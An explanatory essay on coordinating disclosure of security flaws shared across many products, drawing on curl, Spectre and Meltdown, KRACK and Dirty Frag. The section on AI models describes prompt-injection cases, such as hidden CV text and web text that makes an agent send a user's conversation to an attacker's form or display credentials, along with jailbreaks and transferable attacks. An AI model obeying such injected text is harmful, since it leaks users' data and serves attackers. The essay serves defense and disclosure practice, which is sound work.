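# Coordinating disclosure when one AI flaw affects many products

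## How coordinated disclosure works, and what a shared model changes

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it once fixes are ready or a deadline passes. The practice developed over about thirty years around ordinary software, where one company or project usually owns the faulty code. Many products now depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that one company trains and many others build on. A flaw in that model can appear in all of those products. Models from different companies also tend to fail in similar ways, so one attack may work against several of them. This makes it much less clear whom the finder should tell, in what order, how long the flaw should stay secret, and what the public should hear when nobody has a complete fix.

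### The stages, through one bug in curl

curl is a free program and library that a great deal of other software uses to move data across the internet. In autumn 2026 its maintainers received a report of a serious flaw in the way it handled uploads. curl could go on using a piece of memory after releasing it, a mistake that programmers call a use-after-free. As curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), explains in *A UAF turned RCE*, this is especially bad when an attacker can influence what lands in that memory in the meantime, because the program may then do something its authors never intended.

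CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports to affected vendors and publishes notices. A coordinator is often unnecessary for a single bug in a well-run project.

At curl, the reporter files the flaw on HackerOne, a website for security reports, where only the reporter and curl's security team can see it. Stenberg (2025) describes the next steps in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Someone on the team answers within the first hour, on average. The team then triages the report: it checks whether the claim is true, whether it concerns security, and how serious it is. Most reports fail these checks. For the few that pass, the team and the reporter agree on a severity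 (low, medium, high or critical) and work out a first patch.

In 2025, the curl team put patches for low and medium severity flaws into curl's public source code with no mention of security. It held back patches for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before the release, since anyone watching the public code might work out the flaw from the patch. Meanwhile, the team wrote an advisory, a public notice with the affected versions, the possible consequences of the flaw and the change that removes it.

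Each flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue. This one is CVE-2026-92392. Much of the later work depends on this number. For another curl flaw, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page lists the curl version in each release of the Debian operating system and marks it vulnerable or fixed. An administrator can use the number to quickly check whether a machine needs attention.

On 7 October, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the next release would come out early, on 14 October, because of this flaw. The post gave the flaw's CVE number and severity but withheld how it worked. Makers of open-source operating systems and curl's paying support customers were to get the details and the fix ahead of time. Everyone else got both on the 14th. CERT-FR, the French government's response team, listed the curl flaws by number the same day in *Multiples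 vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026). Deployment, the last phase, was then up to everyone who runs curl.

Handling reports privately takes effort, and curl now does less of it. Since 26 October 2026, the project has required finders to report low and medium flaws in public, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The maintainers could no longer keep up with the number of reports, and over 90% of recent submissions were rated below "high".

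### The deadline

None of these stages forces a vendor to hurry. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Before the team existed, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team instead gave vendors 90 days, which became the customary deadline. As of July 2025, 95.5% of the flaws reported under this rule had been fixed before the details were published.

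The 90-day deadline is getting shorter. Silvanovich announced in November, in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), that Project Zero will start publishing after 60 days in February 2027 and after 30 days in January 2028. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days.

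Both organisations argue that secrecy no longer lasts, because AI models make it more likely that two people will find the same bug independently. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero is nevertheless making the change gradually, because vendors warned that an abrupt one would expose flaws while they were still learning to fix them faster.

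Both also keep a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using, and allow some flexibility in hard cases. Anthropic will agree on a different timetable where the fix requires a change to a technical specification. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five exceptions in 12 years, including Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that many companies had to address together. A flaw that many products share will often need this flexibility, but many people are also in a position to find it.

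### When several vendors must act

In the two-party case, a finder deals with one vendor who can fix the flaw alone. The curl bug nearly fits, although the fix had to pass through operating system makers before it reached many users. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has a fix but users remain exposed because the companies that build on its work have not yet put it into their own products.

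Multi-party disclosure is coordinated disclosure in which several vendors must act on the same flaw. The stages are the same, but each vendor moves through them at its own speed. CERT/CC notes that every recipient may have to validate the report separately. One vendor may accept it in a day while another disputes it for a month. The first vendor to release a patch may reveal the flaw, because attackers can study the patch and then attack products that don't have a fix yet.

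When a flaw affects many products, those told of it usually agree to an embargo, keeping it secret until a set date. Someone has to choose the date and decide who is important enough to be told. Project Zero generally asks vendors not to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about whom to include. Since 2025 it has instead published the vendor's name, the product and the report date within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. This gives companies further down the supply chain a reason to ask their supplier about the flaw, but it helps only if they know they depend on that supplier, which is often uncertain with AI models.

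### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

The models in question are large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and reply by repeatedly predicting the next token. A company that builds a product on such a model writes standing instructions for it, known as the system prompt. The product sends these to the model with the user's request and any material the task needs, such as a web page or an email, and the model receives it all as one sequence.

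This makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, where the recruiter doesn't see it. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system to do this.

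Database software had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent place to put this barrier, because it processes commands and data alike as tokens from which to predict the next one.

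Developers can train a model to prioritise its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a second program that looks for attacks. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword the same attack without limit. The problem was still unsolved in June 2026, when *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP. Fogel gave the same cause, a single token sequence with no reliable privilege boundary inside it.

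A complete fix may still be possible. David C says only that there may never be one, and a different kind of model might allow a real separation. For now, the stronger protection lies outside the model. For example, injected text can't make an assistant leak a document by email if the assistant can't send email. David C therefore recommends that a model handling material from a stranger should have only the privileges that the stranger would have. Fogel mentioned a related rule of thumb from Meta that, without human approval, an agent should combine at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Even this is a partial fix, meaning one that blocks some forms of an attack or limits its damage but leaves the cause in place. Fogel pointed to research in which attacks worked with only two of the three.

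A jailbreak is a different kind of attack, usually by the user, who words a request so that the model gives output its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, but not necessarily on other models. A transferable attack is developed on one model and also works on others. A jailbreak or a prompt injection can be universal, transferable, both or neither. Models learn to refuse during training, and developers cannot test every possible wording in advance.

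### Three reasons why many products share a flaw

Three parties may be able to do something about a flaw in an AI product:

- The model developer trains the model.
- The product vendor builds a product on it, and decides which tools and data the model can reach.
- The deployer runs that product in an organisation, and controls its settings and who uses it.

One company can fill more than one of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own chatbot. Which of these parties should hear about a flaw first depends on why several products have it.

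The simplest way for one flaw to affect many products is for them all to use the same model. Suppose a CV-scoring tool and a bank's customer assistant both send their text to one developer's model. A jailbreak that works on the model will probably work in both products, unless one of the vendors has added its own filter. The developer can reduce the risk in every product by updating the model. The vendors cannot retrain it, but they can restrict what their products do with its output while they wait for the update. They can do this only if somebody tells them about the flaw, and a finder who tests the model directly may not know which products use it.

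Products can also share a flaw without sharing a component, because different developers' models fail alike. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, describes tests of two products that have little in common. Mozilla's Tabstack is a cloud service that lets AI agents use the web, and Cotypist is an autocomplete program whose model runs entirely on the user's Mac. Hidden text on a web page made Tabstack send the user's conversation to a form that the testers controlled. Text in a local document made Cotypist suggest wrong words and display the user's credentials. The damage was smaller with Cotypist because it cannot act by itself and a person must accept its suggestions with a keystroke.

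Brave makes a browser that competes with Mozilla's, but both vendors confirmed that the findings were accurate. Brave used a different attack text for each product and did not name the models, so the tests show a common weakness but do not measure how well one attack transfers. In a case like this, each developer can train its own model to resist and each vendor can limit its own product, but no single party can supply a shared patch for a coordinator to distribute. Brave reported to each vendor separately.

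Finally, the common element may be the ordinary software around the model, which runs it, loads files and calls other programs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites CVE records for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries that developers use to build and run models. The library's maintainers can fix such a flaw, and vendors must then adopt the new version, as they would with curl.

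An ordinary software update can sometimes fix a flaw that allows attacks through a prompt. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a catalogue entry for flaws of this type, had 29 CVE records attached in November 2026. One concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program built around a language model. The flaw was in a single function, and upgrading from version 2.52.0 to 2.53.0 removes it. The update changes how the program handles outside text but doesn't reduce the model's general tendency to follow such text.

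These causes can look identical from the outside. A finder can narrow them down by trying the attack on the model alone, without the product, and then on another model. If it works on the model alone, its developer needs to know. If it works on several developers' models, telling only one of them will leave the others exposed. If it works only inside one product, the finder should start with the vendor and ask where the faulty code came from.

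### Where the ordinary procedure stops fitting

The most awkward difference is that describing the technique can be enough to reproduce it. Project Zero has long defended publishing unfixed bugs on the ground that a typical report covers one link in a chain of flaws, and that turning it into a working attack takes skill and money. But it also acknowledged that attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work, such as design errors. Many prompt attacks need little further work, since a reader who understands the idea can write a new version in plain language. This difference from ordinary software has shrunk now that AI also helps attackers exploit conventional bugs. Even so, an advisory in curl's style, with every relevant detail, could amount to publishing the attack, while one that omits the technique may give deployers too little information to test their own systems.

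Triage is harder because the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Cattell and colleagues observe that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states, so a report needs to show a rate and not just one bad answer. Repairs also have to be judged by how often the attack still succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a repair cuts the success rate from 40% to 2%, an attacker who can try 100 times still has about an 87% chance of getting through. This is one reason David C recommends logging what the model does. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, and the failed attempts can reveal them.

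So "fixed" has no settled meaning. Mozilla confirmed a fix for Tabstack on 1 June 2026, 19 days after Brave's report, and Brave verified it. By Brave's own reasoning, the fix cannot have removed the underlying weakness, so it must have stopped the demonstrated attack and perhaps some similar ones. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor just to agree on whether a bug was fixed, so its new deadline runs whether or not the bug is fixed. Such a rule would avoid an argument that might never end about whether a prompt injection was fixed, but it would also mean publishing on a fixed day even if users had no real protection.

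A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and products connect to it over the internet, so the developer can repair it once for everybody, without waiting for thousands of administrators to install a patch. But the change often has no version number that users can see. Cattell and colleagues point out that the problem can no longer be reproduced after the change, and that CVE identifiers for hosted services are rare. A deployer has nothing like Debian's list to consult. An outside researcher may be unable to show that the flaw ever existed, or to tell a real repair from a chance run of refusals.

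By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model cannot update the copies in use, because anyone can download the files. The developer can release a better version, and a careful deployer may switch to it. Others will keep the old files, or a modified copy under another name, and the developer will usually have no list of people to warn. An attacker can also keep the old files and practise on them unobserved. Waiting 90 days may give the developer time to improve the next release, but it will not stop the technique from working on copies already downloaded.

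## Spectre and Meltdown: a long embargo that leaked

In 2017, chip makers had a similar problem with processors they had already sold. Most modern processors save time through speculative execution. While a processor waits for data from memory, it predicts which instructions the program will need next and starts on them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work still leaves a trace in the cache, a small store of recently used data that is much faster to read than main memory. An attacker can cause the processor to read a secret speculatively and then fetch data from a location that depends on the secret. The attacker's program then times its own reads from each possible location. The fastest read shows which location was already in the cache, and this reveals the secret. Horn (2018), a researcher at Project Zero, used this method to read protected memory on a Linux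 machine at about 2,000 bytes per second. Horn described three variants, of which the first two are known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown. According to Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018), an attack from one virtual machine could reach the memory of another on the same computer, which alarmed cloud companies that run many customers' programs on shared hardware.

Intel and Arm both told Project Zero that the attacks used processor features that worked as intended. Paul Kocher, who also discovered Spectre, made the same point at an October 2018 workshop. According to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*, Kocher thought it could take up to 30 years for manufacturers to stop making vulnerable chips, even if safe designs already existed, because embedded devices keep using old models. Until then, there would be only partial fixes. Operating system makers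 could counter Meltdown by moving the kernel, the core of the operating system, into a separate memory space that ordinary programs could not reach. Spectre required other software changes and new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its manufacturer can update. Some of these measures were weaker than hoped. AMD warned in *LFENCE/JMP Mitigation Update for CVE-2017-5715* that one defence it had recommended against Spectre might not be sufficient on some of its chips.

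### Seven months of secrecy

Horn reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The first report left out Meltdown, which Project Zero had considered unlikely to work. The team tested it and reported it by late July.

Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have fallen on 30 August. Intel (2018) told Congress that Project Zero had consulted the companies working on fixes and moved it to 9 January 2018. The new date made the planned embargo just over seven months long.

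Meanwhile, other researchers were finding the same flaws, and Horn's post credits ten who reported them before publication. One was Michael Schwarz of Graz University of Technology, whose team finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel immediately. Schwarz waited nine days for a reply, according to an article in The Verge quoted in Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*. These researchers all kept quiet, but an attacker who found the same flaws would have had no reason to report them.

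The repair work was also partly visible, because Linux is open source and its developers discuss changes on public mailing lists. On 31 October 2017, Hansen, an Intel engineer, posted *KAISER* (2017), a set of 23 patches that moved most of the kernel out of the reach of ordinary programs. Hansen presented them as protection against a lesser problem, attacks that reveal where the kernel sits in memory. The patches typically slowed a computer by about 5%, and in one test by roughly 30%, which was a large slowdown for that purpose. By December, LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, said the patches had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure".

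A stronger clue, which pointed to the mechanism, came from AMD. On 26 December, AMD engineer Lendacky (2017), in *x86/cpu, x86/pti*, proposed leaving the new protection switched off on AMD processors, on the grounds that their design blocked forbidden memory references, "including speculative references".

On 2 January 2018, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) connected the Linux patches and the AMD message to similar changes in test versions of Windows and to maintenance that Microsoft and Amazon had scheduled for their cloud services. It also drew on a July 2017 blog post in which the researcher Anders Fogh described an unsuccessful attempt to read kernel memory through speculative execution. Google published the next day, six days earlier than planned, because it thought the growing speculation about the flaw made attacks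 more likely.

The secret could leak without anyone handing over a confidential document, although some people may have talked. According to *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* (corbet, 2018), rumours of a processor flaw were going round before LWN first covered the patches in November. curl's maintainers could hold back the patch for a serious flaw until shortly before a release because such patches are usually small. The Linux change, by contrast, consisted of 51 patches, and by December the developers were on version 163 of the series. They removed revealing comments from the code, but they could hardly hide such a large change to the way Linux manages memory.

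### Who knew, and when

The chip makers chose whom to tell, and at first they overlooked Google. Project Zero had told them by email that nobody else knew, including the rest of Google, and that it was now up to them to inform others. SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) reports what happened next, as described by Matt Linton of Google's incident response team at the Black Hat security conference that August. The chip makers missed the part of the email about Google, so they started notifying companies such as Microsoft and assumed that Google already knew. Linton's team found out in mid-July, 45 days after the report. Project Zero hadn't told its own employer because it didn't want to give Google an advantage over other vendors.

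The same panel described several more gaps, reported in SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). The joint effort didn't cover web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working attack through a browser. The vendors mostly communicated through the chip makers until early November, when the chip makers, some of the researchers and a few vendors met in person. Eric Doerr of Microsoft called the meeting a turning point and praised a Google engineer for explaining Google's defence against Spectre to its competitors. Linton said everyone had been afraid to talk to one another before then.

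Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, was officially told only at the end of November, about six weeks before the planned date. Its representative, Christopher Robinson, said he had to press hard for other Linux companies to be let in, even though they helped write the fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the Linux kernel, said in remarks reported by eWeek that Intel kept the Linux companies SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical apart, never told Oracle, and wouldn't let the developers talk to each other. Kroah-Hartman also wrote in the slides *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux* (2018) that most of the world runs kernels that do not come from such companies. Telling only Linux vendors would therefore miss many of the people who needed the fix.

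FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, got even less time. Its security team received a briefing in late December under a non-disclosure agreement. Tetlow (2018) told users on 8 January, in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, that the late notice had delayed the team's fixes. The FreeBSD Foundation (2018), the project's charity, arranged for FreeBSD's security officer to attend the briefing. The invitation came through the Foundation's existing relationship with Intel, and a project without such a contact might not have heard at all.

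Early notice also gave the largest cloud companies a commercial advantage. On 3 January, Google could say that it had already protected its systems. Tung's *Meltdown-Spectre* reports that DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, had to tell its customers the same day that the embargo had prevented it from properly understanding the possible effects. Even CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public announcement.

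### The companies' case to Congress

On 24 January 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had informed CERT/CC and US-CERT (the US government's computer emergency team), and whether anyone had considered the effects of secrecy on infrastructure and other technology firms. The committee published the replies on 22 February, according to SC Magazine.

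All seven companies defended the embargo as normal industry practice. Intel explained that it mainly sells components, so it needed computer makers and cloud providers to test updates and deliver them to users. To develop the fixes, it first told a core group, then gave a wider group of customers only what they needed to install them. Intel argued that telling more people would probably not have produced fixes faster but would have increased the risk of a leak.

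The first part of that argument looks weak given the accounts from Red Hat and FreeBSD. Robinson described outside Linux companies that contributed to the fixes once they were allowed in, and Tetlow said that late notice had slowed FreeBSD down. The worry about leaks has better support. Doerr, who thought the chip makers could not risk telling everyone, was amazed that the secret lasted as long as it did with "thousands of people" working on it. But the clues The Register used came largely from companies that already knew, so keeping FreeBSD out until December did not prevent them.

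Responsibility was also unclear. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reported that the companies said Project Zero had set the date. Linton said that the chip makers "owned the embargo" and decided who could know. According to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that it had also left the chip makers to decide whether to inform the government. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* adds that Google does not assess the risks of flaws in other companies' products. Project Zero had handed the problem to the chip makers and stepped back, as it would have done with an ordinary bug, but these chip makers were competitors who didn't normally share information.

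Intel said it had intended to brief governments before 9 January but that the leak came first. US-CERT learned of the flaws on 3 January, when the public did. Intel declined to testify at a Senate hearing on 11 July 2018, where John Thune, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public. Arm's representative, Joyce Kim, told the hearing that Arm had also done so, but only after telling the manufacturers that use its designs (MeriTalk, 2018).

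The senators were particularly unhappy that Chinese companies had known first. Thune said the committee had confirmed that Huawei was one of them, and CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* cites press reports that Intel had also told Alibaba and Lenovo. Intel was following its rule of telling those who could help to protect users, and Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". But the rule left out anyone whose job was to warn others. Intel said that most industrial control systems were at low risk because they rarely run unfamiliar programs. That may well be right, but the agencies that would have to advise power companies and hospitals had no chance to check it before the news broke.

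### Manion's testimony

The most useful assessment came from Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the Senate committee that disclosure between one finder and one vendor was largely a solved problem, while multi-party disclosure was not. He recommended following the supply chain and described three tiers of notification:

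1. Initial notifications go to the originating vendors, who made the faulty component and have the most ability to fix it. Here, these were Intel, AMD and Arm.
2. Secondary notifications go to downstream vendors who build on that component, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple. Originating vendors whose own policies don't permit a long embargo also belong here, and a coordinator may tell them only shortly before publication.
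3. Tertiary notifications are rare. They go to major service providers, to the companies that keep patches flowing over the internet, and to critical infrastructure operators and emergency response teams if the flaw affects them severely.

Large companies can belong in more than one tier. Google and Microsoft each make operating systems and run cloud services, so there were two reasons to tell them early.

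Manion also distinguished horizontal from vertical supply chains. In a horizontal chain, many vendors must each change their own product. In a vertical chain, one vendor produces the fix and others must pass it on, as when Intel writes microcode and a computer maker delivers it to customers. Spectre and Meltdown involved both, since several chip makers needed their own fixes and each had customers further down the chain waiting for them. A flaw shared by several developers' AI models can involve both too.

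In either case, a vendor that publishes its patch early can expose other vendors' users who are still waiting for theirs. Manion said that coordinators therefore sometimes withhold notice from a vendor whose policy conflicts with the embargo. He thought the KRACK flaws in Wi-Fi also illustrated this choice. This makes perfect fairness difficult even with a neutral coordinator.

Manion concluded that flaws affecting more companies need shorter embargoes, even though more companies then have work to do. He gave no formula, but a simple calculation shows why. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per month of leaking the secret, independently of the rest. The probability that ten organisations keep it for seven months is then 0.995⁷⁰, or about 70%. For fifty organisations, the probability falls to about 17%, and they would have to publish after six weeks to bring it back to 70%. These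 numbers are invented and real leaks aren't independent, but a secret is harder to keep for long when more organisations know it. The drawback of a shorter embargo is that some vendors will not have finished when it ends.

Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" overall. Competing chip makers had cooperated, and large software and service companies had protected many users at once. But he thought the process put too much weight on preventing a leak. The vendors could have included more companies and warned the government sooner without any new procedure. He also thought a case this large was never likely to stay secret through a long embargo, since public information had begun to appear in November.

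CERT/CC had an interest in this conclusion, because it was one of the organisations the vendors had left out. But Manion knew of only a few cases, out of tens of thousands over 30 years, in which an organisation that CERT/CC had told privately leaked the information. He knew of no leaks by US-CERT. He admitted that telling more people would increase the risk of a leak, but thought the risk was worth taking.

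Manion was less certain about governments. Vendors sell to many countries, and a government that receives a warning may be a customer, a regulator or a possible attacker. Microsoft had a programme that gave qualifying governments five days' notice of flaws, but these flaws became public six days early, so the notice would have arrived too late. He also did not think one global coordinator could handle every case. He suggested a more formal network instead, building on CERT/CC's existing ties with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands.

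### Updates that caused new problems

Some of the updates caused serious problems. Intel's new microcode made computers unstable and caused unexpected reboots. A Windows update stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting. Another conflicted with antivirus programs. Manion also lists Lenovo computers that could become inoperable under SUSE's version of Linux and a secure remote access program that could no longer connect.

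The most serious mistake was in an update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 that was supposed to stop Meltdown, which lets a program read the kernel's memory. Instead, the update allowed any user to read that memory and take complete control of the computer, so people who had installed it promptly were in some respects worse off than those who hadn't.

Kocher blamed the faults in the early microcode on a rush that left little time for testing. Manion blamed a lack of lead time in some cases, but also the difficulty of changing how a processor and an operating system work together. Intel and Microsoft had both known about the flaws for months, so the six days lost to the leak cannot fully explain the faults. Secrecy may also have contributed, because several of the faults appeared only when an update was combined with another company's product, and a small group can test only a limited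 number of combinations. Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* reports that Microsoft did warn several antivirus makers in advance, but many others were unprepared when the news came out early.

The flaws also complicated the advice to the public. Intel told Congress that every user should install updates as soon as they were available. Manion's advice depended on the user. Cloud providers faced the greatest risk, because strangers run programs on their machines. An individual might gain little from the updates, and the operator of an industrial control system should not install them without thorough testing. The updates also slowed computers down, which individuals might not notice but operators of busy servers would. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes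 a letter in which Thune and the House committee's chairman, Greg Walden, warned that poor coordination and late notice could significantly increase the risk for companies that have to test patches extensively.

### How later processor flaws came out

The day before the Senate hearing, researchers published two more variants of Spectre. By then, some of the companies had changed their behaviour. Thune said that several had told the US government about certain newer variants, probably those published in May 2018, more than a month before they were made public.

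Linux developers noticed a change too. According to Gleixner (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Intel told them reasonably early about L1TF, a related flaw in its processors, and let everyone involved talk to each other. Some difficulties remained, such as bringing in Kroah-Hartman. Gleixner thought good coordination by the owner of the faulty component mattered most. In the same discussion, developer Andy Lutomirski praised Microsoft's handling of a flaw in Intel and AMD chips, so a company that doesn't own the faulty component can also coordinate well.

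More flaws followed, including a group called MDS in May 2019. Linux developers were still racing to keep up that August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#OSSummit* (2019). They now have a permanent procedure for such cases, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *Embargoed hardware issues*. A chip maker can write to a dedicated hardware security team, separate from the one that handles ordinary kernel bugs. The team uses a private, encrypted mailing list and helps coordinate the fix with the other companies and developers involved.

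## KRACK and Dirty Frag: why embargoes break

In the summer of 2017, while the chip makers were keeping Spectre and Meltdown secret, other vendors were under an embargo over a Wi-Fi flaw. The researcher Mathy Vanhoef had found the flaw in WPA2, the protocol that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic, and called the attack KRACK, for "key reinstallation attack".

*KRACK, ROCA, and device insecurity* (Edge, 2017) explains how the KRACK attack works. When a phone or laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. The device installs the key when the third message arrives, then starts counting the packets it sends. If the access point gets no acknowledgement, it sends the third message again. An attacker within range can force this by blocking the acknowledgement. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter to zero.

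The device encrypts each message by combining it with a keystream, a string of random-looking bits produced from the key and the counter. Resetting the counter makes the device encrypt two different messages, A and B, with the same keystream S. The attacker records A ⊕ S and B ⊕ S, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two recordings with ⊕ cancels S and leaves A ⊕ B, so an attacker who can guess one message can read the other. Some software, including Android since version 6.0, had a worse flaw and installed an all-zero key.

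The mistake behind KRACK was in the Wi-Fi standard, so a vendor that had followed the standard correctly probably had the flaw. Patched and unpatched devices could still communicate, so each vendor could fix its products on its own schedule. Vendors needed a common date only to keep the flaw secret.

### OpenBSD's early fix

Vanhoef told the developers of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, about the flaw on 15 July 2017 and included a suggested patch. The plan at that point was to publish around the end of August. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, objected that when a developer writes a fix and "has to sit on it for a month, that is very discouraging". As a compromise, Vanhoef let the developers release their fix early without explaining it.

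The disclosure date moved after the first vendors' replies convinced Vanhoef that the protocol itself was at fault. Vanhoef asked CERT/CC to help, and it sent a broad notification to vendors on 28 August. OpenBSD released its fix two days later. The full details came out on 16 October, together with CERT/CC's notice, *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated to induce nonce* (2017), which listed 15 affected vendors, according to Bekker (2017).

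Vanhoef later called the compromise a bad decision, because others could have worked out the flaw by studying the patch. In future, OpenBSD would hear about flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

OpenBSD maintains that it kept to the terms it had accepted. Matalka (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, relays a developer's account that the project reluctantly agreed to the first embargo but refused to accept the changed rules. In the same discussion, Fichtner (2017) pointed out that 30 August was the end of August, so Vanhoef had hardly made a concession. OpenBSD's Wi-Fi maintainer complained that the industry had kept the public uninformed for at least four months over a simple patch. The maintainer also remembered hearing of the flaw in June, which doesn't match Vanhoef's date.

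OpenBSD broke no agreement in either account. The problem was more likely that nobody settled whether Vanhoef's permission still stood after the common date moved by about six weeks. A similar confusion had arisen in June 2017 over Stack Clash, a memory flaw in several operating systems. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, asked whether a member of the private disclosure list had broken the embargo through an OpenBSD code change. Qualys, which had found the flaw, replied in *The Stack Clash* (2017) that OpenBSD wasn't on the list and that Qualys had contacted it separately. Vendors in separate conversations can easily end up with different ideas of what they have agreed to.

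The KRACK fix was not very silent either. OpenBSD labelled it a security fix and explained that "State transition errors could cause reinstallation of old WPA keys". This is the central idea of the attack, and it was on a public web page for 47 days before the common date. Even so, Vanhoef mentioned rediscovery only as something that might have happened. OpenBSD's users gained nearly seven weeks of protection, apparently without the harm to others that Vanhoef feared. Edge thought de Raadt's complaint was "quite reasonable". Telling OpenBSD later reduces the risk of another early patch, but it leaves the project less time to prepare a fix, as FreeBSD found with Meltdown.

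### Dirty Frag: a secret that was already public

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel's networking code that let an ordinary user of a machine take complete control of it. Hyunwoo Kim discovered them and reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim also sent patches to netdev, the public mailing list for kernel networking.

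On 5 May, the maintainer Steffen Klassert put the fix for one of the flaws into a public copy of the kernel's source code. Two days later, on 7 May, Kim sent the details to the private list for Linux distributions, the projects and companies that package Linux for users. According to Kim's timeline, which john_strinlai quoted in a forum discussion, the terms were a five-day embargo and an agreement that Kim would publish the Dirty Frag exploit if an outsider published one first.

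An outsider did so that same day. SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that Spengler had publicly compared the new fix to the one for Copy Fail, a recent and serious Linux flaw. SiCk read the code change, recognised what an attacker could do without it, and wrote a working exploit. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo, didn't know it was due to end on 12 May, and apologised to Kim at the end of the message.

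The distributions had therefore agreed to keep secret information that had already been in the public source code for two days. James (2026), a developer at the Linux distribution Gentoo, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and said the case showed how quickly people now turn a fix into an exploit.

Kim then published everything, with the agreement of the distributions' maintainers. This revealed more than SiCk's exploit, which covered only one of the flaws. The other had no fix in the kernel yet. A determined attacker might have found that second flaw from the patch on netdev, but Kim's publication made the search unnecessary. The flaws had no CVE identifiers at first, so the SANS Internet Storm Center warned that automatic alerts based on CVE numbers would miss them and that administrators would have to watch mailing lists and the distributions' own advisories.

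Telling the distributions sooner would probably have helped more than guarding the secret better. Their private mailing list allows embargoes of up to 14 days. If Kim had written to it on 30 April, the embargo could still have ended on 12 May, and the distributions would have had an extra week to prepare. They could also have asked Klassert to hold back the public fix.

Kim later said that the fix had accidentally opened another flaw, Fragnesia, for about nine days, although Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, pointed to a conflicting claim. If Kim was right, the leak didn't cause this flaw, because the fix came out before the leak.

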